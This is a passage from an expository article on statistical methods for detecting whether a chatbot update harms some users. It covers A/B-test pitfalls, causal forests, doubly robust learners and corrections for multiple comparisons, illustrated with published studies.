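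The same post describes a simulated test with two million users, in which the new version suits frequent users and the old one suits infrequent users. An experimenter who gives the new version to 10% of users throughout correctly keeps the old version. Another raises the share to 50% halfway through, pools the data and releases the worse version. The changing mix of users causes this wrong decision, although it isn't Simpson's paradox, because neither version is better for both kinds of user. To correct the error, the analyst averages each version's results within each stage, then weights the stages by how many users, across both versions, first arrived in them.

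### Traffic that follows the results

Some experiments automatically adjust the share of visitors who get each version. In Thompson sampling, the probability that a new visitor gets a version equals the estimated chance that this version is the best, based on the results so far. This is meant to send fewer people to the worse version during the test.

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test of this kind, which compared a current message, A, with a new one, B. After day 8 the program sent most of the traffic to A. On day 14 the marketer found no significant difference, because too few people had seen B. The daily figures later showed that B had done better on most days. A still had the higher running average, because results varied from day to day and the two messages had received their traffic at different times. The program kept sending more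 traffic to A because of that average, which made the mistake harder to discover.

Fiez and colleagues correct for this by estimating how each message would have done with all the traffic. They divide each day's successes by the probability of getting that message on that day. In Kohavi's example, the new version's successes become

230/0.01 + 6,000/0.5 = 35,000

or 1.75% of two million visitors, the same answer as weighting the days equally. The old version gets about 30,200, or 1.51%. The correction has a cost when a probability is very small. Each of Friday's 230 conversions now counts 100 times, and they account for about 97% of the variance in the comparison. The difference of 4,800 conversions has a standard error of about 1,500, even though two million people took part.

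Adaptive allocation can also fail at its main purpose. In the Google post's simulations, Thompson sampling produced fewer total conversions than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs, because the early visitors were unlike the later ones. If a chatbot company allocated traffic based on early ratings, its most frequent users could end up determining which version everyone gets. Fiez and colleagues propose a safer method, which splits traffic equally among the versions still in the test and drops a version once the evidence against it is strong enough.

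### Groups that should match but don't

A technical fault can leave the two groups with different kinds of users even when the planned split stays the same. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes a standard check that compares the number of users in each group with the number expected from the planned split. A significant discrepancy, called a sample ratio mismatch, can come from faulty assignment, lost records or errors in data processing. According to the paper, the selection bias behind the mismatch invalidates any conclusion from the test.

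Suppose a company assigns 500,000 users to each version of a chatbot, and 70% of each group is satisfied. The new version sometimes crashes, and the app loses the records of 5,000 of its users, all dissatisfied. Satisfaction among the remaining 495,000 is 70.7%, so the new version looks better. But random assignment would produce a gap of at least 5,000 users less than once in a million tests, so comparing the group sizes would expose the fault.

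The company should run this check on users rather than conversations, because it assigned users to the groups, and the update itself may change how many conversations they have. It should also check that user segments recorded before the test have similar shares in both groups, since two groups of equal size can still contain different mixes of people.

Finding the cause can be difficult. *Categorising Common Challenges* (Kluck and Vermeer, 2019) argues that better experiment platforms alone won't prevent such problems, and tests need people who know the whole software stack.

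If the groups differ in something the company recorded, regression can adjust for it. Wei, Zelditch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Basic A/B testing*, give the error of an unadjusted comparison in a simple linear model:

error = γ × (average of w in the new group − average of w in the old group)

Here w is the characteristic and γ is how much the outcome changes with it. If people who seek advice score 30 points lower, and they make up 20% of the new group and 50% of the old one, the error is −30 × (0.20 − 0.50) = +9 points. But regression can't correct for things nobody recorded, such as the dissatisfaction of the 5,000 missing users. In that case the company has to fix the fault and run the test again.

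### Comparing before and after

If a company releases an update to everyone at once, it can only compare ratings from before and after it. School holidays, a news event or an advertising campaign may have changed who uses the chatbot and what they ask, so the mix of conversations can be very different in the two periods.

A well-known medical example shows what can go wrong without random assignment. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. Adjusting both treatments' results to the mix of small and large stones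 among all 700 patients gives success rates of 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures.

A company can do the same with conversation types. It calculates satisfaction for each type in both periods, then applies the old mix to both. In the opening example, this lowers the new version's score from 81.4% to 71.5%, below the old version's 75%.

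Reweighting can correct only for the types of conversation on the list, though. Bottou and colleagues also found a reversal in data from the search engine Bing. People clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when Bing's software predicted many clicks on the first (7.5% against 6.2%). When the team split the pages into two halves by the predicted clicks on the second advertisement, the difference reversed in both. They warned that an unknown factor could reverse it again. The differences within the halves are also small enough to be due to chance. Random assignment balances unknown factors as well as known ones, so leaving even a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version would be more informative than making many adjustments.

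### When the update changes what people ask

A mix shift can also appear in a perfectly run A/B test, because the update itself can change what people talk about. Suppose the old version's group has 500 everyday chats and 500 requests for advice. The new version's group could have 500 everyday chats and 125 requests, perhaps because people found its advice cold and stopped asking. Or it could have 2,000 everyday chats and 500 requests, because people enjoy chatting with it. In both cases, everyday chats make up 80% of conversations and overall satisfaction is 81.4%, but in the first case the number of requests for advice has fallen by three quarters. A company should report the number of conversations of each type per user alongside the average.

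Satisfaction per conversation is a ratio, and in these cases the update changes its denominator, the number of conversations. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) distinguishes ratios whose denominator the new version can change from those whose denominator it doesn't affect, and urges caution about assuming the denominator is unaffected. That assumption is seldom safe for a chatbot.

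Whether the pooled or the separate figures are right depends on what caused the mix to differ. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, describes a drug whose users recover 50% of the time, against 40% for other patients. Yet among both men and women, the drug's users recover 10 percentage points less often than the others. Men recover more often with or without the drug and were more likely to take it, so the separate figures are right and the drug is harmful. The same numbers could instead come from dividing patients by whether their blood pressure was high or low after treatment. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out part of its benefit, so the pooled figures are right and the drug helps.

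Pearl's general rule, the back-door criterion, has two conditions for splitting the data by a characteristic to measure an effect:

1. The treatment must not influence the characteristic.
2. Splitting by the characteristic must block every route by which something else could affect both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

In Kohavi's example, the day of the week meets both conditions. The new version couldn't change what day it was, and the day affected users' chances of getting the new version and of converting. Comparing the versions within each day therefore gives the right answer. In a before-and-after comparison, conversation type meets the first condition only if the update didn't change what people asked.

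In a randomised test, users' characteristics don't affect which version they get, so the pooled figure needs no correction. The rise of 6.4 points in the opening example would be the update's total effect on satisfaction per conversation, including its effect on what people talk about. But it would be a poor guide to whether people are better off, since a chatbot can raise average satisfaction by driving away people with difficult problems.

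The separate figures can mislead too. Suppose half of the old version's requests for advice are about easy problems, where the answers satisfy users 80% of the time, and half are about hard ones, where they satisfy users 40% of the time. Overall satisfaction with advice is then 60%, as in the opening example. If the update leaves every answer unchanged but the share of easy problems falls to 37.5%, satisfaction with advice falls to 55%. The whole 5-point drop would also come from a changing mix, this time of easy and hard problems within the advice category.

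This is why segments must be defined before users see the new version. A company could pick out everyone who often asked for advice in the month before the test. Random assignment puts the same share of these people in both groups, and the comparison includes those who later stop asking. Pearl proves that an action that improves the result in every subgroup also improves it overall, as long as the action doesn't change the subgroups' shares. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016) points out that a supposed counterexample from 1972 fails because it breaks that condition.

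Labelling each conversation by the user's opening message only partly solves the problem. In a user's first conversation of the test, that message comes before any reply from the new version, but later openings may depend on how earlier conversations went. The company can also give both versions the same set of opening messages and have graders compare the replies. The mix is then identical, so the comparison shows whether the answers got worse, but not whether people stopped asking.

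## Estimating how the effect of an update differs between users

Suppose a company tests an update on 100,000 users and keeps another 100,000 on the old version. It classifies 5% of the 200,000 users as heavy users, based on how much they chatted in the month before the test. An AI grader then checks everyone's conversations for harmful replies.

| Segment | Users per version | Users who got a harmful reply, old → new | Change |
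|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 4.0% → 6.0% | +2.0 points |
| Other users | 95,000 | 2.0% → 1.9% | −0.1 points |
| All users | 100,000 | 2.1% → 2.1% | 0.0 points |

The overall rate hides the rise among heavy users. To check whether the two segments really respond differently, an analyst can fit the regression

harmful reply = a + b × new + c × heavy + d × (new × heavy)

where "new" is 1 for users on the new version and 0 for the others, and "heavy" is 1 for heavy users and 0 for the others. Statisticians call the last part the interaction term. Its coefficient d is the effect on heavy users minus the effect on everyone else, or 2.0 − (−0.1) = 2.1 points. The standard error is about 0.44 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

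A significant effect in one segment but not in another doesn't show that the effects differ, though people who test each segment separately often conclude that it does. Suppose the rate rises by 2.0 points in one segment and 1.5 in another, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only the first rise is significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference of 0.5 is well below its own standard error, which is about 1.3 if the two estimates are independent.

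The interaction also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If the rate doubled in both segments, from 4% to 8% and from 2% to 4%, the interaction would be 2 percentage points, but there would be no interaction on the ratio scale. Percentage points are better for a company that wants to know which segments the additional harmed people are in.

### Many characteristics at once

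Estimating the effect separately for each segment works for a few segments chosen in advance. But ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, and the harmed group may be one that nobody thought to list. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) argue that analysing only pre-registered segments wastes much of the information a large dataset could provide. Causal machine learning methods search the data for characteristics associated with a larger or smaller effect.

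A chatbot test records three things about each user: the version she got, an outcome, and her characteristics before she first saw the new version. These characteristics could include her messages per week, the language she writes in, the age of her account, the share of her past conversations about health or relationships, and how often graders had found harmful replies in those conversations. The outcome should measure harm directly, for example whether she got a harmful reply during the test.

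### Growing a causal forest

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the causal forest, which estimates the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) by averaging many decision trees. A decision tree sorts users with a series of splits, such as "more than 50 messages a week" and then "writes mostly in Spanish", until each user lands in a small group called a leaf. To grow the forest, the analyst

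1. draws a random subsample of users and divides it into two halves,
2. uses the outcomes in one half to choose the splits, each time picking the split that makes the estimated effects vary most between users,
3. estimates the effect in each leaf from the other half, as the average outcome on the new version minus the average on the old,
4. repeats this for many subsamples, and
5. averages the trees' estimates for each combination of characteristics.

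A causal tree splits users by how much the update changes how often they get harmful replies, whereas an ordinary prediction tree would split them by how often they get such replies. If a split puts a share q of the users on one side, and the average effects on the two sides differ by D, the variance in effect between the sides is q(1 − q)D². In the opening example, splitting off the heavy users gives 0.05 × 0.95 × 2.1² = 0.21. Splitting users by language into two equal halves whose effects differ by 0.4 points gives 0.04, so the tree would split by heavy use first.

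Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it never uses the same user's outcome both to choose splits and to estimate effects. Suppose the update affects everyone equally and the analyst tries 20 unrelated splits. The largest of the 20 differences will be almost two standard errors on average, just by chance. If the analyst estimates the effect from the same users, this false difference stays in the result, whereas in fresh data it averages zero. An analyst who builds many honest trees can still use all the data for both purposes, because a user who helps choose the splits in one tree can help estimate the effects in another.

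Honest trees need large samples, though. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) cites simulations of a randomised trial in which forests did better without the separation. This matters less for a large chatbot company, unless the harmed group is small.

The forest also gives a confidence interval for each estimate. The interval is wider when the trees' estimates depend more on which users they included. Wager and Athey prove that the intervals are valid in very large samples under certain conditions, including that the average outcome changes smoothly with users' characteristics.

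### A doubly robust learner

Another approach gives every user a rough score for her own effect, then looks for characteristics that predict the score. Let W be 1 for users on the new version and 0 for the others, π the share of users on the new version, and Y the outcome. Two models predict the outcome from a user's characteristics X, m₁(X) on the new version and m₀(X) on the old one. The score, called a pseudo-outcome, is

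φ = m₁(X) − m₀(X) + (W − π) / (π(1 − π)) × (Y − m_W(X))

The first two terms are the predicted effect. The rest corrects that effect using the error in m_W(X), the prediction for the version the user actually got.

Take users whose true risk of a harmful reply is 2% on the old version and 3% on the new one, in a test with half the users on each. Suppose the model gets the old version right but predicts 5% for the new one, so it puts the effect at 3 points instead of 1. With π = 0.5, the multiplier is 2 for users on the new version and −2 for the others. The average pseudo-outcome, in points, is then

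on the new version: 3 + 2 × (3 − 5) = −1

on the old version: 3 − 2 × (2 − 2) = 3

and the average over both groups is 1, the true effect. A single pseudo-outcome is far too noisy to use alone. One of these users who got a harmful reply on the new version would score 0.03 + 2 × 0.95 = 1.93, although nobody's risk can rise by more than 1.

The method is called the doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, because the pseudo-outcome has the right average if either the outcome models or the assignment probability is correct. In an A/B test the company sets the assignment probability itself, so poor outcome models add noise but no bias. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) bounds the extra error from estimating the outcome models and the assignment probability by the product of their errors. In an A/B test the error in the assignment probability is zero.

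*Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) describes the procedure. The analyst divides the users at random into, say, ten parts and calculates the pseudo-outcomes in each part with models trained on the other nine. A final regression then predicts the pseudo-outcomes from users' characteristics. This regression can be limited to a few characteristics that people can understand and act on, even if the outcome models use everything the company knows.

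### Checking the estimates

A company never observes an update's effect on an individual user, so it can't check these estimates against the true effects. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore don't assume that the machine learning model is accurate. They train it on half the users to produce a prediction, S, of each person's effect, then use the other half to check in three ways whether the predictions reflect real differences between users.

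The best linear predictor test fits the regression

Y = baseline + β₁ × (W − π) + β₂ × (W − π) × (S − average S) + error

Here β₁ is the average treatment effect and β₂ measures how well the predicted differences match real ones. β₂ is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if they are noise or if the update affects everyone equally. A value of 0.3 would mean the analyst should shrink the predicted differences to 30% of their size.

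For the grouped effects, the analyst sorts users by S into groups, often fifths, and compares the two versions within each group. This shows whether the people predicted to do worst did so. The last check compares the average characteristics of the most and least harmed groups. It shows who was harmed but not why. For example, if heavy users were harmed more, the cause might be loneliness that goes along with heavy use, rather than the heavy use itself.

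One random division of the data might give an unusually good result, and an analyst could keep dividing the data until she got one. So the researchers repeat the analysis over about 100 divisions, report the median estimate, and double the median p-value. In some datasets, simple subgroup comparisons had suggested that effects differed, but their method detected no difference.

A vaccination programme tested in an experiment in Haryana, India, may have harmed one group of villages. The programme combined reminders, word of mouth through well-connected villagers, and phone credit for parents who brought children for vaccination. About 9.1 children a month completed their vaccinations in the 25 villages with the full programme, compared with 6.6 in 78 comparison villages. But in the 20% of villages with the lowest predicted effect, the programme reduced the number by a statistically significant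 8.0 a month. The estimated loss was 6.3 with a different machine learning method.

The villages that did worst had higher vaccination rates beforehand. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small payments may have weakened parents' own motivation. The size of the loss is uncertain, because a fifth of 25 villages is only five. A drop of 8.0 is also more than the comparison villages' average of 6.6, so it could happen only where vaccination started well above that average.

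Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, objects that grouping users by predicted effect relies on an estimated CATE, so errors in the estimate carry over into the results for each group. These errors tend to understate harm. The group with the lowest predicted effects will usually include some users who were not badly harmed and leave out some who were, so its average loss will be smaller than that of the truly worst-off group of the same size. A clear loss in the lowest group is therefore still a warning, but a result near zero is only weak evidence that no users were badly harmed.

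Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, evaluate the ranking itself. An analyst looking for harm would rank users in fresh data from the most predicted harm to the least. For each share u of users at the top of the ranking, she calculates

TOC(u) = average harm among the top share u − average harm among all users

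TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. In the earlier example, the update lowers satisfaction by 0.50 for 1% of users and raises it by 0.02 for the rest. If the ranking is perfect, the average effect on the top 1% is 0.515 lower than the average effect on all users, and the average effect on the top 10% is 0.047 lower. The gap falls to zero once the group includes everyone. If the ranking is useless, TOC is zero for groups of every size.

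Two common summaries of the curve are AUTOC, which is the area under it, and the Qini coefficient, which multiplies each value by u before adding them up and so gives little weight to the people at the very top. In simulations with 400 people, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that AUTOC worked better when the treatment affected 10% of people or fewer, and Qini could do better when it affected more than half. If every user's score is equally noisy, getting an equally clear signal for the harmed 1% in the example would take about seven times as many users with Qini as with AUTOC.

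Ranking users also allows a fair comparison between machine learning and simpler rules. A company could test whether a causal forest finds harmed users better than a list of users sorted by past warning signs. If both score near zero, either the effect is much the same for everyone or neither ranking captures how it differs.

### Where these methods fail

These methods can miss harm to a small group of users. In the example with the harmed 1%, the worst fifth would have an average loss of only 0.006 even if the ranking were perfect, because 19 of every 20 people in it gained. The analyst can look at the worst 1% or 2% instead, but this requires a much larger test.

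Causal forests have a similar weakness. Splitting off the harmed 1% scores 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.52² = 0.0027 on the variance formula. A split into two equal halves whose effects differ by only 0.11 scores higher, so the tree would make that split first. It may still find the harmed 1% in a later split if enough of them are left in the branch. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning can miss real differences when there are many characteristics and few people.

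More users won't help if the company has no data on the characteristic that determines whom the update harms. Suppose an update helps half the people who ask about relationships and harms the other half by the same amount, depending on whether they have a friend to talk to. Without data related to that, the company will estimate an effect of zero for all of them. Kallus warns that characteristics can predict the effect better for some people than for others, so some harms show up in the estimates while others are averaged out. He recommends including sensitive characteristics, or stand-ins for them, when there is reason to worry about particular groups. Even then, no experiment can show exactly how many individuals an update harmed.

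The methods can also accurately estimate the effect on the wrong outcome. A causal forest trained on thumbs ratings would rank the easily swayed users from the earlier example among those who benefited most, even though they got far more harmful replies. The result would pass the checks because these users' ratings really did rise.

### Assistants that helped some people and hurt others

In field experiments, AI assistants have had opposite effects on different people. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half the agents, chosen at random, had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send, edit or ignore the draft.

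Average customer ratings rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% overall, did not change significantly. So customers were slightly happier, but no more of their problems were solved. The researchers then divided the agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment:

| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating | Change in dissatisfied customers | Change in repeat contacts |
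|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | Not significant |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | Not significant |
| Third fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | Not significant |
| Fourth fifth | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

Among the best agents, those who used the assistant spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

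The size of these differences is doubtful because some agents reach the top fifth partly by luck, and their ratings would drop the next month with or without an assistant. Comparing agents only with others in the same fifth removes this problem, but comparing them with agents in general does not. If the fifths count equally and the change in the fourth is zero, the five changes in rating average about +0.16, nearly four times the overall effect. Unequal numbers of working days and changes in agents' luck could each explain some of that gap. Luck is less likely to explain the rise in repeat contacts, because the researchers did not sort agents by that measure.

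Ni and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who studied technical support for business customers. A GPT-based assistant helped those support agents solve more problems per hour, without changing average service quality. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, but this difference between agents was much milder than the losses at Alibaba.

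In a 2023 experiment in Kenya, weaker-performing small business owners did worse when given a GPT-4 assistant for business advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 322 of 640 owners were randomly chosen to get the assistant. They used it through WhatsApp, while the others received standard business guides, according to Columbia Business School.

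The average effect on revenue and profit was not statistically significant. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those above it may have done over 15% better. Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain after correcting for multiple tests, so the evidence for harm is stronger. Effects did not differ significantly by gender or by how often people had used ChatGPT before, so splitting the results by those characteristics would not have revealed the difference between weaker and stronger businesses.

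Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it. Graders comparing the assistant's replies to the two groups would probably have found little wrong. The harm showed up only because the researchers kept asking about revenue and profit for months.

All three studies compare having an assistant with having none. An update replaces one assistant with another, usually a similar one, so its effects may differ less between users and be harder to detect. OpenAI's, Meta's and xAI's public accounts of the real updates described earlier mostly give averages, and none uses these methods to estimate which users did worse. Meta's heart-emoji experiment came closest because it broke down the rise in hearts by type of conversation, but hearts measure only what people liked.

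## Chance findings and missed harms in subgroup searches

A company that searches its test results for harmed users may mistake chance differences for harm or miss real harm. Suppose an update affects nobody, and an analyst compares the old and new versions in 100 independent user segments. At the usual 5% significance level, she should expect about five significant results, two or three of which will look like harm. The chance of getting none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Statisticians call a significant result that arose by chance a false discovery.

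### How chance produces convincing subgroups

In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 subgroups with no true effect, and three came out significant. They were developing methods for Snap, which makes Snapchat, and note that an internet company can divide its users in millions of ways.

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly worked, reducing vascular deaths within a month from 11.8% to 9.4%. As Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains, the researchers then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be:

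| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini and appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns. An interaction test would not have exposed the mistake. If each sign had about as many patients on aspirin as on placebo, the difference between Libra or Gemini and the other signs has a p-value below 0.02. That p-value is misleading because the researchers picked those two signs for looking worst, out of 66 possible pairs among the 12 signs.

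This result is easy to dismiss because few people believe that star signs affect aspirin. People could more easily mistake a chance result for teenagers or late-night users for a real effect, because they can quickly think of a plausible explanation.

An analyst can have this problem even if she runs only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions are about health care or the military. He could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. He reports one comparison, but would have reported another if the data had been different.

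A chatbot analyst who suspects that an update is worse for "vulnerable users" has similar freedom. She could look at teenagers, heavy users or people who have mentioned distress, and she could define heavy users as the top 5% or the top 10%. If the update affects nobody, but any of ten independent comparisons could support her suspicion, the chance that at least one shows statistically significant harm is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single comparison fixed in advance.

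Gelman and Loken object to taking a p-value at face value when the researcher thought of the interaction only after seeing the data. They do not accuse these researchers of cheating, and have often thought of interactions this way themselves. They add that the problem would be much smaller with large real effects, large samples and precise measurements. An analyst looking for rare harms seldom has these.

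### How many significant results are false

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman and Van den Bulte, 2022) estimated how often statistically significant results are false discoveries, meaning the true effect is zero, using 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. The estimated share was 18% to 25% for results significant at the 5% level and 28% to 37% at the 10% level. The rates were this high mainly because about 70% of the effects were truly zero.

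A search through segments could easily do worse, because segments are smaller than the whole test. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a formula for the share of significant results that are false:

false share = α × π / (α × π + power × (1 − π))

Here α is the chance of a significant result when there is no effect, π is the share of comparisons with no true effect, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an update harms one segment in ten, so π is 0.9, and the analyst counts only significant harm, so α is 0.025. Then 22% of her findings of harm are false if power is 80%, and 53% are false if power is 20%.

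Kohavi and colleagues examine a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The new page had 12 conversions from 75 visitors, and the old page had 3 from 82. A test that small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. The researchers calculate that even if a third of such changes really work, the result had a 63% chance of being false.

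Even when the harm is real, a statistically significant estimate from a small segment tends to exaggerate it. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful replies in a segment by 1 percentage point, and the standard error is also 1 point. An estimated rise is significant only if it is above 1.96 points, so every significant estimate is at least about twice the true rise, and the average one is about 2.5 times the true rise.

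### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

Kohavi and colleagues also derive a simple rule for the number of users needed on each version. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. With n users on each version, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), where σ² is the variance of the outcome. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives about

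n = 16 × σ² / δ²

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is p(1 − p). To detect a rise in harmful replies from 5% to 6% of users, a company therefore needs

n = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 7,600 users on each version

A fuller calculation, which allows for the slightly larger variance at 6%, gives about 8,200.

These users must all belong to the segment being studied. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. For a segment that size, a company needs 7,600 / 0.0015, or about 5 million users on each version. OpenAI could run that test with about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but a chatbot with fewer than 10 million users would have too few even if all of them were included. Detecting a rise half as large, from 5% to 5.5%, would take four times as many people.

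This also assumes the company knows exactly who is in the segment. In the earlier example, only 12% of the users a classifier flagged were at risk. If the other flagged users had the same 5% rate of harmful replies and the update did not affect them, the required number would rise to about 47 million on each version.

Medical AI has the same shortage of data. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, calculated that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates takes roughly 8,000 people per group. None of its 78 subgroups was that large. The median had 308 people, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 75% of subgroups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable test, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by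 three. The largest apparent gap was in a subgroup too small for a precise estimate.

Offline tests can also be too small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models, one that gives unsafe replies to 1% of prompts and one that does so for 0.5%. Telling them apart with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. None of the eight test suites it examined reached that power, and the best had 59%.

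A study needs fewer people if it measures a more common outcome, such as flattery instead of hospital admissions. Peto suggests the same for cancer trials, where looking at recurrence as well as deaths may give more stable differences between subgroups.

### Testing fewer segments, or correcting for many

A company can limit false discoveries by naming a few segments, the outcome, and the expected direction of the effect before the test. But it may then overlook harm to a group it didn't think of. Peto would take a single prespecified subgroup somewhat more seriously than others, but warns that listing several in a protocol can still lead to badly wrong answers.

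Someone who tests several segments can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at 5% or less, but it requires larger segments. These are the numbers needed to detect the same rise from 5% to 6%:

| Segments tested | Significance level for each | Users needed in the segment, per version |
|---|---|---|
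| 1 | 5% | 7,600 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 12,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 18,100 |

The number of tests also depends on which groups the analyst compares. Comparing each of 100 segments with every other takes 4,950 tests. *meval* (2025), a toolkit for testing AI models on subgroups, runs fewer tests by comparing each subgroup only with a complementary group.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share of the flagged segments, called the false discovery rate. The analyst

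1. chooses the highest rate she will accept, q,
2. sorts the p-values of all m segments from smallest to largest,
3. gives the p-value in position k a limit of q × k/m,
4. finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and
5. flags that segment and all those before it.

Here is an invented example with ten segments and q = 5%:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
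| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The analyst flags the segment in position 3, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the p-value in position 4 is within its limit. She would have flagged six segments without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

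The guarantee holds on average over many searches, so any one list can contain a larger share of false discoveries than q. It also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, which may not hold when segments overlap. Adding many segments where harm is unlikely lowers the limits for the rest.

At Snap, Xie and colleagues used the procedure with q = 20% on an experiment with a new layout. The procedure flagged English-speaking countries as doing worse than average, and the team realised that the layout was suppressing good content in English. Their method tests whether a segment differs from the average, so it can also flag people who gained, but less than others. A company looking for harm should check whether the segment's own effect is negative.

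The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can decide whether a finding about vulnerable people is treated as statistically significant. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 518 comparisons between groups of people using GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. Twelve sizeable differences passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but only five passed a stricter correction that limits the chance of any false discovery. All five concerned what people talked about. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions when people at high psychological risk described distress caused by outside events, a gap of 27 percentage points, but this difference passed only the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Chu and colleagues treat it as exploratory, partly because several of their groups were small.

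### Shrinking the estimates

Another approach is to estimate all the segments together in a hierarchical model. The model assumes that the segments' true effects vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, and estimates both from the data. It then pulls each segment's estimate towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage:

adjusted effect = μ + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (estimate − μ)

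SE is the standard error of the segment's own estimate. Suppose the mean effect on harmful replies is zero and τ is 0.5 points. An estimated rise of 2 points shrinks to 0.4 points in a small segment with an SE of 1 point, but only to 1.6 points in a large segment with an SE of 0.25 points.

Peto recommends an informal version for medical trials, relying mainly on the overall proportional effect and giving little weight to each subgroup's own result. This is clearly right for subgroups defined by star sign. It also lets evaluators roughly predict the effect on vulnerable users without a separate test. If an update makes harmful replies 20% more common for everyone, the rate rises by 1 percentage point in a segment that starts at 5%, but by only 0.2 points in one that starts at 1%.

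Gelman co-wrote a 2012 paper called "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons", but in a 2014 blog post, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*, he admits that he now spends a lot of time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible because picking out one striking comparison is risky, but much less so if the analyst estimates all the comparisons together and shrinks the noisy estimates.

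Shrinkage works worst when harm is concentrated. If the update raised harmful replies by 5 points in one small segment and did nothing elsewhere, the model above would estimate a rise of only about 1 point for that segment. A model that allows for a few extreme effects would shrink that estimate less. So would a model that pulls it towards the estimates for similar segments, such as other groups with past distress, provided the update also harmed those segments.

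### Collecting more evidence

The most direct way to check a suspicious segment is to test it again on new users. If an update affects nobody, a search of 100 segments will produce about 2.5 false findings of harm on average, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing significant harm again. Repeating the test leaves about 0.06 false findings on average. But a second test takes time and exposes more people to possible harm.

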